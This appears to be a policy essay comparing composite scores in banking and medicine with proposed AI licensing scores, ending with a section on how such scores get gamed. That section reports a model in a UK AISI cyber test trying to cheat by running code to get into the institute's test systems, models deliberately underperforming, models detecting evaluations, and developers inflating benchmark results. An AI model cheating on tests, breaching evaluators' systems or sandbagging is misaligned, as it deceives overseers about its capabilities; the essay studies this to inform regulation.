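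At the start of December 2026, the Federal Reserve was still preparing the final rule, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Walker (2026) reported in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that the gap between American and Basel surcharges had by then reached a record. Two official versions of a score with the same purpose can evidently differ for years.

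### Ratings by bank examiners

American supervisors also give each bank a confidential soundness rating, called CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners rate each component from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), then give the bank a composite rating on the same scale.

Under the agencies' 1996 policy, examiners set the composite rating by judging how much each component matters in the particular bank, with special attention to management, rather than by averaging the components. A bank with five 2s and a 4 for liquidity averages 2.3, but an examiner who thinks it could run out of cash next month can give the bank a composite of 4. The composite can therefore reflect a fatal weakness even if no formula anticipated it.

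A poor rating has legal consequences. A bank with a composite of 4 or 5 goes on the government's list of problem banks. To count as "well managed", a bank needs a 1 or 2 on both the composite and the management rating. If a bank in a financial group loses that status, the group generally needs the Federal Reserve's approval to start new kinds of financial business or buy companies that do such business. If the group doesn't fix the problem within 180 days, the Federal Reserve can order it to sell the bank. This is a competence use, since groups whose banks have good ratings are freer to expand.

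Ratings that rely on judgement can vary between examiners and go out of date. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied banks that federal and state examiners inspect on a fixed rotation. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, so a bank's legal position depended partly on whose turn it was to inspect. Cole and Gunther (1998) found that once a rating was more than about six months old, a statistical model using the bank's published accounts usually predicted failure better than the rating did.

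Both findings are relevant to proposals for expert panels to judge AI models. A panel can notice something a formula misses, but two panels may disagree about the same model, and a judgment about a model may become outdated even faster than one about a bank.

### One deficient component

The Federal Reserve uses a separate system to rate financial groups with at least $100 billion in assets. It grades capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, without combining the grades into a composite. The two lowest of the four grades are Deficient-1 and, for more serious problems, Deficient-2.

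Until 2025, a group with a deficient grade on any component did not count as well managed. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve decided that a group could have one Deficient-1 and still count as well managed, so better grades on the other components can now offset one weak grade. A group still loses that status if it has two Deficient-1 grades or a single Deficient-2, so every component has a minimum grade.

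Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that the old rule gave one grade too much weight. Many large banking groups had sound capital and liquidity but did not legally count as "well managed", often because of a poor grade for governance, the most subjective of the three grades. The change also brought the system closer to CAMELS, under which a bank can often earn a composite of 2 despite one weak component.

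Michael Barr, her predecessor, voted against it. Opponents argued that poor governance often comes before financial trouble, so good capital and liquidity grades shouldn't make up for it. They also argued that a bank has less reason to fix a deficiency that has no consequences for it.

Silicon Valley Bank is a good test of the two positions. In 2022, examiners gave its parent company a Deficient-1 for governance and controls but acceptable grades for capital and liquidity. The bank failed in March 2023 after a depositor run. Under the 2025 rule, the parent would have counted as well managed.

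That partly supports Barr. The old rule did flag the company, but the bank failed anyway, because losing the status mainly restricts expansion and does nothing directly about a large bet on low interest rates. The acceptable liquidity grade was also wrong, or at least badly out of date. Like the old rule, an AI rule could easily flag the right company and impose the wrong consequence, for instance by requiring more paperwork from a developer whose model needs better security.

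The stronger argument against the 2025 rule is that governance and capital aren't interchangeable, because capital absorbs losses that have already happened and governance affects whether anyone notices the next ones. A compromise that kept governance as a requirement and allowed one deficiency elsewhere would have answered much of Barr's objection, but not Bowman's complaint about subjectivity.

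### Credit ratings in law

A credit rating is a private company's opinion, given as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower or a bond is to repay. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. By the 2000s other rules also used ratings to help determine what money market funds could hold and how much capital banks needed.

A 2001 American rule shows how directly this worked. It set the capital a bank needed against bonds backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages:

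| Rating | Risk weight | Capital for a $100 million holding |
|---|---|---|
| AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB | 100% | $8 million |
| BB | 200% | $16 million |

Moving from a BBB to an AA rating cut the capital requirement by four fifths. A high rating was therefore valuable even to a buyer who did not believe it. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that the rating agencies were selling "regulatory licences", and that their income no longer depended on being right. Bond issuers also usually paid for their own ratings and could switch to another agency.

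The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 bonds backed by pools of other debt and found that a leading agency had often allowed larger AAA portions than its own main model supported. Bonds with the biggest adjustments to their AAA portions later suffered worse downgrades.

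Congress responded with Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which ordered federal agencies to find every rule that relied on credit ratings and replace the ratings with another standard of creditworthiness. Congress wanted to stop regulators and investors from relying on ratings mechanically, and to end the official endorsement that made a mistaken rating so damaging.

One drawback of removing credit ratings is that, under the main American capital rules that followed, a loan to a very strong company generally needs as much capital as a loan to a weak one, because regulators did not find a substitute they trusted more than a flat rate. Ratings had also ranked default risk among ordinary companies reasonably well for decades. The failure was concentrated in new products with short histories, which the agencies rated on the same letter scale as everything else.

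An AI score could fail in the same way. A company that builds a respected index might serve its readers well for years, then come under pressure once a single point is worth millions to the developers whose models it tests. Many of those models would also be new and have short histories.

### The mortgage cut-off at 620

The FICO score summarises how reliably an American has handled debt, on a scale from 300 to 850. Its publisher keeps the formula secret but gives approximate weights: 35 per cent for payment history, 30 for amounts owed, 15 for the length of the credit history, and 10 each for new credit and the mix of loans. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many American mortgages, advised lenders to look especially carefully at borrowers below 620. Much of the mortgage industry used that threshold, although no law set it.

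Keys and colleagues (2010) used the 620 line as a natural experiment. A borrower with a score of 621 is almost the same risk as one with 619, so loans just above and just below the line should perform about equally if lenders treat the borrowers alike. The researchers compared risky mortgages that lenders had sold to investors between 2001 and 2006. Among loans made with little proof of income, about twice as many went to borrowers with scores just above 620 as to those just below it.

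The loans just above the line also defaulted about 10 to 25 per cent more often, although their borrowers had slightly better scores. The researchers concluded that loans above 620 were easier to sell, so lenders checked those borrowers less carefully. The effect appeared only in loans where such checks would have mattered, which supports this explanation.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014) agreed that defaults jumped at 620 but disputed the explanation. They argued that lenders took the 620 cutoff from Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guidance and used it to decide when a closer look was worth the cost, whether or not they planned to sell the loan. In their data, defaults could jump at 620 even where the share of loans sold did not. If they are right, the jump is not evidence that selling loans made lenders careless.

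The disagreement matters a great deal for deciding what caused the financial crisis, but much less for designing a threshold. On either account, lenders examined borrowers less carefully just above the line, which cancelled out those borrowers' small advantage in score. This did not require cheating, because lenders could take a line meant to direct attention to weaker cases as a sign that borrowers above it needed less scrutiny.

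The same could happen to AI models that score just below a hazard threshold. A regulator could check by giving a random sample of them the full examination it gives to models just above the threshold. If the exempt models turned out to be more dangerous than those just above it, the threshold would itself be causing harm.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Banks have better data. The systemic-bank score uses amounts of money that appear in audited accounts, and another firm usually has a record of the other side of each transaction. A bank that sells its derivatives on 30 December really does hold fewer of them the next day. A model that deliberately fails a test keeps all its abilities, and no second set of books would reveal it. (This and other forms of gaming differ enough from window dressing to need their own treatment.)

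Annual averages are only a partial guide for AI. They work for banks because a bank would have to give up business to keep its score low all year. Repeated, unannounced tests would help against a developer that prepared a special version of its model for one test date, but not against a model that fails such tests every time.

Bank supervisors can also check many of their measures against outcomes. More than 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2014, which is enough to show whether poor ratings came before failures. Lenders have records of millions of defaults. AI regulators have no comparable record of the catastrophes they most want to prevent.

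The systemic-bank score is a partial exception, since it predicts the damage from events that rarely happen. Credit Suisse, which UBS took over in a 2023 rescue, is a rare example of a designated bank that collapsed. Regulators still gave the score legal force, but they kept the consequences moderate. A high score makes it more expensive for a bank to be large, by raising its capital surcharge in steps, but doesn't close the bank or stop it from doing business. The committee rescores the banks every year and moves them up or down a step if necessary. In the November 2026 assessment, BNP Paribas's surcharge rose to 2 per cent and MUFG's fell to 1 per cent (Walker, 2026, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*).

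A wrong score in this system costs a bank some money or leaves it with somewhat too little capital, and the bank must still follow other rules. An AI regulator could copy this approach by using a composite score to set how much outside testing or security a developer must pay for. The precedent gives much less support to using a score alone to decide whether a model may be released.

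## What do composite scores in medicine show?

In the United States and Germany, a composite score largely determines which patient gets a donated liver. Medicine also uses composite scores to judge whether a drug works and whether a graduate may practise, and researchers can check all these scores against years of results. The liver score is the closest precedent for a licensing trigger because a formula determines most of the ranking once a hospital enters the test results.

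### From waiting time to MELD

Since the mid-1990s, American policy has been to give scarce livers to the sickest patients first. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care ranked ahead of other patients. Within each group, the system ranked patients by their Child-Turcotte-Pugh score. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* explains that this score gave each of five signs of liver disease 1 to 3 points and added the points with equal weights. The total could only run from 5 to 15, so many patients tied, and time on the waiting list broke the ties.

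*Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) describes how easily transplant centres could exploit these rules. Centres could list patients years before those patients needed a liver. One of the five signs was fluid in the abdomen, which doctors graded by judgement. Being in intensive care raised a patient's priority even more. According to a newspaper report that Snyder cites, some University of Illinois patients officially in intensive care spent weekends at home, and one was at a restaurant when a liver became available. The university had to pay $2 million.

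The replacement, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), originally used three blood tests. Creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, bilirubin rises as the liver fails, and the INR measures how slowly blood clots. With ln for the natural logarithm:

MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Results below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4. Scores run from 6 to 40, and a higher score means higher priority. A hypothetical patient might score as follows:

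| Test | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 2.0 mg/dL | 6.63 |
| Bilirubin | 4.0 mg/dL | 5.24 |
| INR | 1.5 | 4.54 |
| Constant | | 6.43 |
| Total | | 22.84, rounded to 23 |

MELD lets an improvement in one test offset a decline in another. If this patient's creatinine fell to 1.0 while bilirubin rose nearly sixfold, the score would stay the same. Offsetting is easier to defend in MELD than in a capability index because all three tests are used to predict one outcome, death within three months. Researchers first developed the model for patients having a particular liver procedure, then tested it on a wider range of patients and on the American waiting list, according to *Prognostic Abilities and Quality Assessment of Models for the Prediction of 90-Day Mortality in Liver Transplant Waiting List Patients*.

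The weights are therefore estimates that researchers can check against deaths. General capability indices have no comparable outcome to check against.

Basing the weights on data doesn't settle what the score should be for. MELD estimates how soon a patient will die without a transplant, but not how long the patient would live with one. Germany adopted it in 2006, and the evidence on what followed conflicts. *Prognostic Abilities* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell from about 20 to 10 per cent. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival and Waiting List Mortality in a Country with a Low Donation Rate* reports that the ratio of waiting-list deaths to active patients nearly doubled nationally. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, five-year survival after a transplant dropped from 79.9 per cent in 2005 to 60.3 per cent in 2012.

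The number of transplants at the Charité also halved over that period, so the score was not the only cause. But when livers are very scarce, treating the sickest patients first means that those with better prospects wait until they are very sick too.

### Gaming before and after the change

Hospitals used intensive care much less after MELD removed the reward for doing so. Snyder found that the share of transplant patients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4 to 13.4 per cent after the change, even though patients were slightly sicker on average.

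The drop was largest where centres competed for the same livers. In areas with several centres, the share fell from 26.8 to 14.1 per cent, while in areas with only one it fell from 13.8 to 10.4 per cent. Intensive care patients in competitive areas also became sicker, which suggests that centres had stopped using intensive care admission to gain priority for healthier patients. Snyder warns that the link with competition may not be causal.

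More surprisingly, he found no sign that the old gaming had diverted livers away from the sickest patients. Competing centres each seem to have moved their own sickest patients to the top of the list, so their efforts largely cancelled out. Similarly, if AI developers all inflated their scores by about the same amount, their ranking might not change. With a fixed threshold, however, every inflated score would be closer to passing.

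Blood tests are harder to manipulate than a decision to use an intensive care bed, but a hospital can still report false data. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so MELD gives the maximum creatinine value to anyone who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week. If a hospital falsely reported dialysis for the patient in the table, the score would rise from 23 to 29. The same false report would add 13 points for a patient with normal creatinine.

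German doctors exploited this rule. In 2012 an anonymous caller reported the university hospital in Göttingen, and auditors found falsified records in 75 per cent of the cases they examined, according to *A revealing scandal* (Rehsmann, 2023). Some of the patients had never had the dialysis their doctors reported. Auditors also found manipulation in three other liver programmes. The hospital in Leipzig admitted wrongly registering 38 people as dialysis patients between 2010 and 2012, according to *Transplant scandal prompts German reforms* (Medical Xpress, 2013).

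Zeier (2021), in *The Silence of Organizations*, blames competition between centres, hierarchies that discouraged staff from speaking up, and doctors' desperation to save their own patients. He considers money a minor motive. Treating doctors could also enter data directly, and no outside body checked them until 2012. Since then, most centres have given data entry to separate coordinators, and the German Medical Association audits transplant programmes.

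Courts acquitted Göttingen's head surgeon in 2015 and 2017, partly because falsifying this data was not a crime at the time. A regulator that relies on a score therefore needs to make false reporting an offence from the start. The scandal may also have harmed the public, since the number of donated organs fell by almost 13 per cent in 2012, according to Associated Press' *Organ donations fall in Germany after scandal* (2013).

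### How the formula disadvantaged women

Even without cheating, MELD also put women at a disadvantage, although it was more objective than the system it replaced. Muscle produces creatinine, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman can have lower creatinine than a man whose kidneys work equally well. Cafarella (2022), in *Improving Liver Allocation*, a briefing paper for the US transplant network, cites research that this lowered women's scores by between 1 and 2.4 points. According to *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, women's transplant rate was 9 per cent below men's before MELD and 14 per cent below it afterwards.

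After adding sodium in 2016, the network introduced MELD 3.0 in July 2023:

MELD 3.0 = 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6, plus 1.33 for women

Albumin is a blood protein that falls in liver disease. The two subtracted terms reduce the effect of low sodium when bilirubin is high, and of low albumin when creatinine is high. Creatinine levels above 3 are now counted as 3. With a sodium level of 133 and an albumin level of 2.5, the patient in the table would score 26 if male and 28 if female.

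The new formula predicts deaths only slightly better overall, scoring 0.869 compared with its predecessor's 0.862 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Most of the benefit went to women. Of the 221 women in the test data who died, a net 33 moved into a higher-priority band, compared with a net 12 of the 293 men who died.

Some specialists objected to including albumin in the score because doctors can raise a patient's level by infusing it. The committee kept it because it improved the predictions. An AI regulator would face the same choice whenever its most informative test was also one of the easiest to manipulate.

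The results since 2023 are mixed:

- AASLD's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women* (2024) reported that transplant rates for men and women had become equal. The lead researcher had helped develop MELD 3.0.
- UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025) reported that the gap in the chance of a transplant within 90 days had narrowed from 5.7 to 3.2 percentage points.
- Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, found early gains for women that faded by September 2024.
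- Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, found no significant improvement in the survival gap on the waiting list. Their figures put it at about 1 percentage point before the change and half a point after, but it shrank because survival fell more for men.

Together, these studies suggest that the revision helped women get transplants but did not remove the disadvantage. Blood tests don't capture part of the cause, which is that a small patient can't take a large liver. Tanaka and colleagues found that the difference in transplant rates between the sexes disappeared once they adjusted for height. The developers of MELD 3.0 had considered height but chose sex because it had a larger and more consistent effect. That was a sensible way to predict deaths, but even perfect predictions would not solve the problem of liver size.

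### When doctors can depart from the score

Blood tests can understate how urgently a patient needs a transplant. A person with liver cancer may have fairly normal results while the tumour grows too large for a transplant to be worthwhile. In such cases, doctors can ask a national review board for an exception score. Patients with sudden liver failure can go to the top of the list regardless of their score.

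Exceptions also need adjusting. In Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022), transplant surgeon Julie Heimbach recalls the effort to correct an "over prioritization" of liver cancer. Women also receive fewer exception points because more men than women get liver cancer. The network now ties most exception scores to the median score of recent transplant recipients near the donor hospital. HRSA, the agency that oversees the network, announced the latest values in *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026).

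The number of exceptions is a useful check on a score. Cafarella reports that almost two thirds of candidates under 12 had an exception score under the old formula for children, and treats this as evidence that the formula needed changing. An AI regulator that allowed overrides could publish how often it overrode the score and in which direction.

### When the least serious event decides a drug trial

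Drug trials often measure success with a composite endpoint, such as death, heart attack or stroke, whichever comes first. Combining these outcomes produces more events to compare, so a trial can detect an effect with fewer patients or in less time. But the usual analysis counts a mild event as heavily as a death.

The DREAM trial, published in 2006, gave 5,269 people at high risk of diabetes either the drug rosiglitazone or a placebo. Its main endpoint was diabetes or death.

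| | Rosiglitazone (2,635 people) | Placebo (2,634 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or death | 306 | 686 |
| Diabetes | 280 | 658 |
| Death | 30 | 33 |
| Heart failure (not in the composite) | 14 | 2 |

The drug cut the risk of "diabetes or death" by about 60 per cent, but nearly all the benefit came from fewer diagnoses of diabetes. Almost the same number of people died with the drug as without it. Heart failure was rare but more common with the drug, and the endpoint did not include it.

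The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, warns that a composite can mislead when the drug mainly affects the least important component, or when a more serious event becomes more common. A composite describes a drug's overall effect reasonably well when its components are of similar importance. The FDA therefore asks companies to specify their endpoints and analyses in advance and to report every component separately.

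It also asks them to look beyond each patient's first event. In RENAAL, a trial of the drug losartan for kidney disease in diabetics, 52 per cent of first events were a doubling of creatinine, 19 per cent were kidney failure and 29 per cent were deaths. If a patient's creatinine doubled before their kidneys failed, these figures include only the doubling. When the researchers counted all the events, losartan also reduced kidney failure, though not deaths. In this trial, examining the components partly strengthened the case for the drug.

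### Requiring success on every endpoint

For some diseases, the FDA expects a drug to succeed on each of two endpoints, called co-primary endpoints. One approach for migraine drugs requires an effect on both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. A large effect on pain can't make up for no effect on the other symptom.

Like any rule that requires a pass on every part, this one leads to more rejections by bad luck. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting each of two independent effects has a 64 per cent chance of detecting both. The FDA refuses to relax the statistical standard to compensate. Instead, it recommends larger trials, with about a 90 per cent chance of success on each endpoint, and advises against more than two co-primary endpoints unless they are clinically very important.

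If a drug can pass by succeeding on any one of ten independent endpoints, a useless drug has about a 22 per cent chance of appearing to work, so the FDA requires a stricter standard for each endpoint. Some trials combine mandatory criteria with flexible ones. A common measure for rheumatoid arthritis, for example, requires a patient to improve on two specified features and on at least three of five others.

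Stuart Pocock and colleagues proposed another response in 2012, called the win ratio, which ranks outcomes by seriousness instead of giving them weights:

1. Pair every patient who received the drug with every patient who did not.
2. Compare each pair on the most serious outcome, such as death. The patient who died later, or not at all, wins.
3. If that does not separate them, compare them on the next outcome, such as hospital admission.
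4. Divide the drug group's wins by its losses.

Suppose that, out of 10,000 pairs, the drug group wins 900 and loses 600 on death, then wins 2,000 and loses 1,500 on hospital admission. The win ratio is 2,900 divided by 2,100, or 1.38. A 2018 trial of tafamidis, a drug for a rare heart disease, used this kind of ranking, and the FDA approved the drug the next year.

People can probably agree that death is worse than a hospital admission more easily than they can agree on how many admissions equal a death. But even when outcomes are ranked, a less serious one can determine most of the result if the most serious one is rare. In DREAM, death would have decided only about 2 per cent of the pairs, and diabetes would have decided most of the others that had a winner. An AI index that ranked catastrophic failures first would have the same problem if its tests almost never produced one.

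### Who passes a medical licensing exam?

Suppose an exam has two parts, 90 per cent of candidates reach the minimum on each, and the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. If candidates must pass both parts, about 83 per cent pass. If they only need to average at least the minimum, about 93 per cent pass. The additional 10 per cent of candidates all score below the minimum on one part and make up for it on the other. Whether they should be doctors depends on what the parts measure.

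The United States Medical Licensing Examination requires candidates to pass every stage, called a Step. Within a written Step, however, they need only a sufficient total score, so strong biochemistry can offset weak pharmacology.

From 2004 to 2020, Step 2 also had a clinical skills test, in which candidates examined 12 actors playing patients. Candidates had to pass three parts in the same sitting: gathering and interpreting information, communication, and spoken English. If the three scores had been added together instead, a candidate with excellent medical reasoning could have passed with English that patients struggled to understand. About 95 per cent of first-time candidates from American and Canadian schools passed, compared with roughly three quarters of those from schools in other countries.

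The best evidence for a separate communication standard is a 2007 Canadian study by Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues of 3,424 doctors who had taken a similar exam. Regulators later upheld more complaints against doctors with low communication scores, even after the researchers took account of the doctors' written scores on clinical decisions. A total score could have hidden this weakness in communication.

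Cost was the main argument against the American test. In 2013, Elmer Philip Lehman and Jason Guercio estimated that students collectively spent more than $1 million for each one who failed it twice. The organisers suspended the test during the pandemic and abandoned it in 2021. A separate standard can measure something important and still cost too much for the number of unfit candidates it identifies.

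In January 2022, Step 1, the written test of basic science, switched from numerical scores to pass or fail. Hospitals had been using the scores to choose trainees, although the exam was meant to help decide who was fit for a licence. Its organisers put the standard error of the difference between two scores at about 8 points, so a 10-point gap between applicants could easily have been luck. Students also neglected other parts of their training to gain a few more points.

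The competition continued after the change because many hospitals turned to the written Step 2 exam, which still has a numeric score. The Step 1 pass rate for first-time candidates from American and Canadian medical schools also fell, from roughly 95 to 91 per cent. The passing standard rose slightly on the day of the change, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from students working less. An AI regulator that publishes exact scores should likewise expect buyers and insurers to use them for decisions they were never meant to support.

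### How the medical composites earned trust

MELD earned trust mainly because researchers could test whether its predictions were wrong. Patients on the waiting list die or survive within months, and a national registry records their outcomes alongside their test results. HRSA's *Current policy & guidance* lists public monitoring reports from three, six and twelve months after the introduction of MELD 3.0, and critics could use the registry data to dispute its success. The score also had a narrow purpose, and doctors could challenge it for an individual patient. Germany used the formula without independent checks on the data and lost much of that trust.

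Drug trials depend on different safeguards. A company has to choose its composite before it sees the results, and the FDA can look at the components and use clinical judgement before approving a drug.

A score for an AI system that does one job in a hospital could meet most of these conditions, but catastrophic attacks are too rare for a score meant to predict them to do so.

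## How would a licensing score be gamed?

Some German hospitals falsified dialysis records, large banks shrank at year-end, and Nvidia designed chips to fit under an export limit. All of them knew the rule and changed an input that was easy to change. A composite AI score would give developers more inputs to choose from, because points on any test count towards the threshold.

### Why a composite invites gaming

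*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extends economists' standard model of pay from one task to several, some easier to measure than others. If all the tasks draw on the same limited attention, higher pay for one pulls attention away from the rest. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and the model shows that they can be right. When an important task is hard to measure, a fixed wage can be better than any bonus.

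A licence works like a very large bonus. If it depends on four tests, a developer has a reason to move staff to those tests from work the tests don't measure, such as checking how a system handles contradictory instructions. A rich developer could hire more people instead, so that work might suffer less than in the model.

A licence is granted all at once when a score reaches the threshold, whereas a bonus usually grows with each improvement. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this situation as a game in which one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting candidates, and the other, a candidate, sees the rule and can spend money or effort to change its own features. A candidate that already passes changes nothing. One that fails finds the change that would get it accepted for the least money or effort, and makes it if acceptance is worth more than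 that. If a school favoured children from homes with many books because those children tend to do well, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

With a weighted average, the cheapest change is easy to find. The developer divides each test's weight by the cost of gaining one point on it, and puts all its effort into the test with the highest ratio until there are no more points to gain. Suppose the score is used to judge competence and the tests have equal weights. Model B scores 55, so it needs 20 more points on a single test to reach 60. With invented costs, its options are:

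| Test | B's result | Cost per point | Cost of reaching 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 50 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Mathematics | 55 | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Biology | 25 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cyber | 90 | $50,000 | impossible, with only 10 points left |

B's developer would spend everything on writing, and B would get its licence with 25 in biology. Raising biology's weight to 0.4 wouldn't change the order. An extra $100,000 would then add 2 points to the composite through writing and 0.8 through biology. (In practice each further point probably costs more than the last, so a developer might spread its effort over two or three tests.)

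None of this requires cheating. B's average may have risen because B really does write better. But a regulator that wanted proof that B is fit for work involving biology has no new evidence of that.

If the score is used to identify hazards, the developer can game it even more easily. Model A scores 60 on all four tests. If it loses one point in writing, its composite falls to 59.75 and it escapes the extra duties, though its cyber ability is unchanged.

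The geometric mean would prevent B from raising its score enough through writing alone, since B would need 105 out of 100 in writing. It wouldn't stop A, whose score would still fall to 59.75. A separate cyber threshold would stop A, because doing worse in writing doesn't change the cyber score.

### Inflated scores

A developer can also raise a score without making the model better at anything. Developers sometimes train on test questions, either deliberately or because the questions were in text collected from the web, and the model then partly remembers the answers. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, cite documented cases in GPT-4, Llama 2 and other leading models. They argue that easy questions are more likely to leak word for word, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. A contaminated benchmark may therefore give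 overall scores that are too high while its hardest questions still distinguish between models.

Developers can also test many versions of a model and report only the best. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on it shortly before releasing Llama 4. Singh, Nan and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them.

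Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, disputed much of this. It said that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than normal error, that any developer could test several versions, and that picking the best of 50 adds only about 11 points, which fade as new votes come in. It also objected that a simulated gain of 100 points depended on an arbitrary assumption. That objection looks fair, since the gain is about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of the study and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

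The point about normal error doesn't help Arena much, though, because random error is what lets a developer benefit from testing repeatedly and keeping the best result. Suppose a system's true composite is 57, the threshold is 60, and each attempt has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The system has a 7 per cent chance of passing on one attempt, a 50 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten, and an 85 per cent chance in 27. Later votes can correct a lucky score on a leaderboard, but a licence would stay in force unless the regulator tested the system again.

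Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, so the result doesn't carry over to a leaderboard with human voters. But a regulator's tests would probably look more like ArenaHard than like the leaderboard.

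The model that earns a high score may not be the one the public gets. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on its leaderboard was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions privately, but a pre-release score now counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers who give Arena's users early access must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release.

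Models can also inflate their own scores by cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its capability tests, and treats the number of attempts it detected as a lower bound. In one cyber test that a setup error had made impossible, the model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A regulator that looked only at final scores could mistake successful cheating for ability, and the developer might not know about the cheating either.

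### Deflated scores

Models can also score below their real ability. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models could sometimes do this when told to, but that AISI had not yet found evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

A low score is harder to interpret if the model detects that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

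A model can recognise a test without deliberately failing it. Anthropic's own audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit examined behaviour rather than capability, so it doesn't show that any capability score was too low. But its findings make it risky for a regulator to assume that a model works the same way in a test as in use.

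A developer might also deliberately get a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, because customers would see the score as a sign of a poor product. That is plausible for a large drop on a famous benchmark. But Model A needs to lose only one point, which no customer would notice, and customers may never see the results of a confidential government test.

### Pressure on the compiler

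Influencing the people who compile an index is sometimes easier than changing what they measure. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company, using an equally weighted average of scores on ten topics. Governments cared a lot about their rank, and some set official targets for it.

In 2017, a draft of the World Bank's next Doing Business report showed China falling to 85th place. The bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital at the time. The law firm WilmerHale, which the bank hired to investigate, reported in 2021 that senior officials had pressed the team to improve China's position. Staff tested changes to the method, such as including Hong Kong's data, and eventually altered some of China's data. The published report ranked China 78th, the same as the year before. The investigators also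 found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition.

Kristalina Georgieva, the World Bank's chief executive in 2017, rejected the findings about her role. By then she led the IMF, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her in the post. The World Bank ended the ranking in September 2021. Its replacement, *Business Ready*, gives countries separate scores on three broad areas and no overall rank.

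Esposito and Zhang describe this kind of pressure with a simple model, in which a company can work to shift an index's weights towards tests that suit it. The company has more to gain from this when a good score is worth more and when whoever compiles the index is easier to influence. They suspect that companies mostly influence which tests go in, rather than the weights. Model B would pass without any improvement if the regulator gave cyber enough weight or dropped the biology test.

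### Defences and their costs

Keeping the test questions secret makes gaming harder, since a developer can't easily train on questions it has never seen. But Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from the decisions made under it. Secrecy also weakens a developer's right to contest a result, since it can't point out faults in questions it isn't allowed to read.

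Esposito and Zhang suggest a good compromise, which is to keep the current questions secret but publish who runs the tests, how they choose question writers and check for leaks, and when they retire questions. A regulator could also publish the retired questions and let an independent reviewer see the current ones when a developer appeals, although the developer would have to trust the reviewer.

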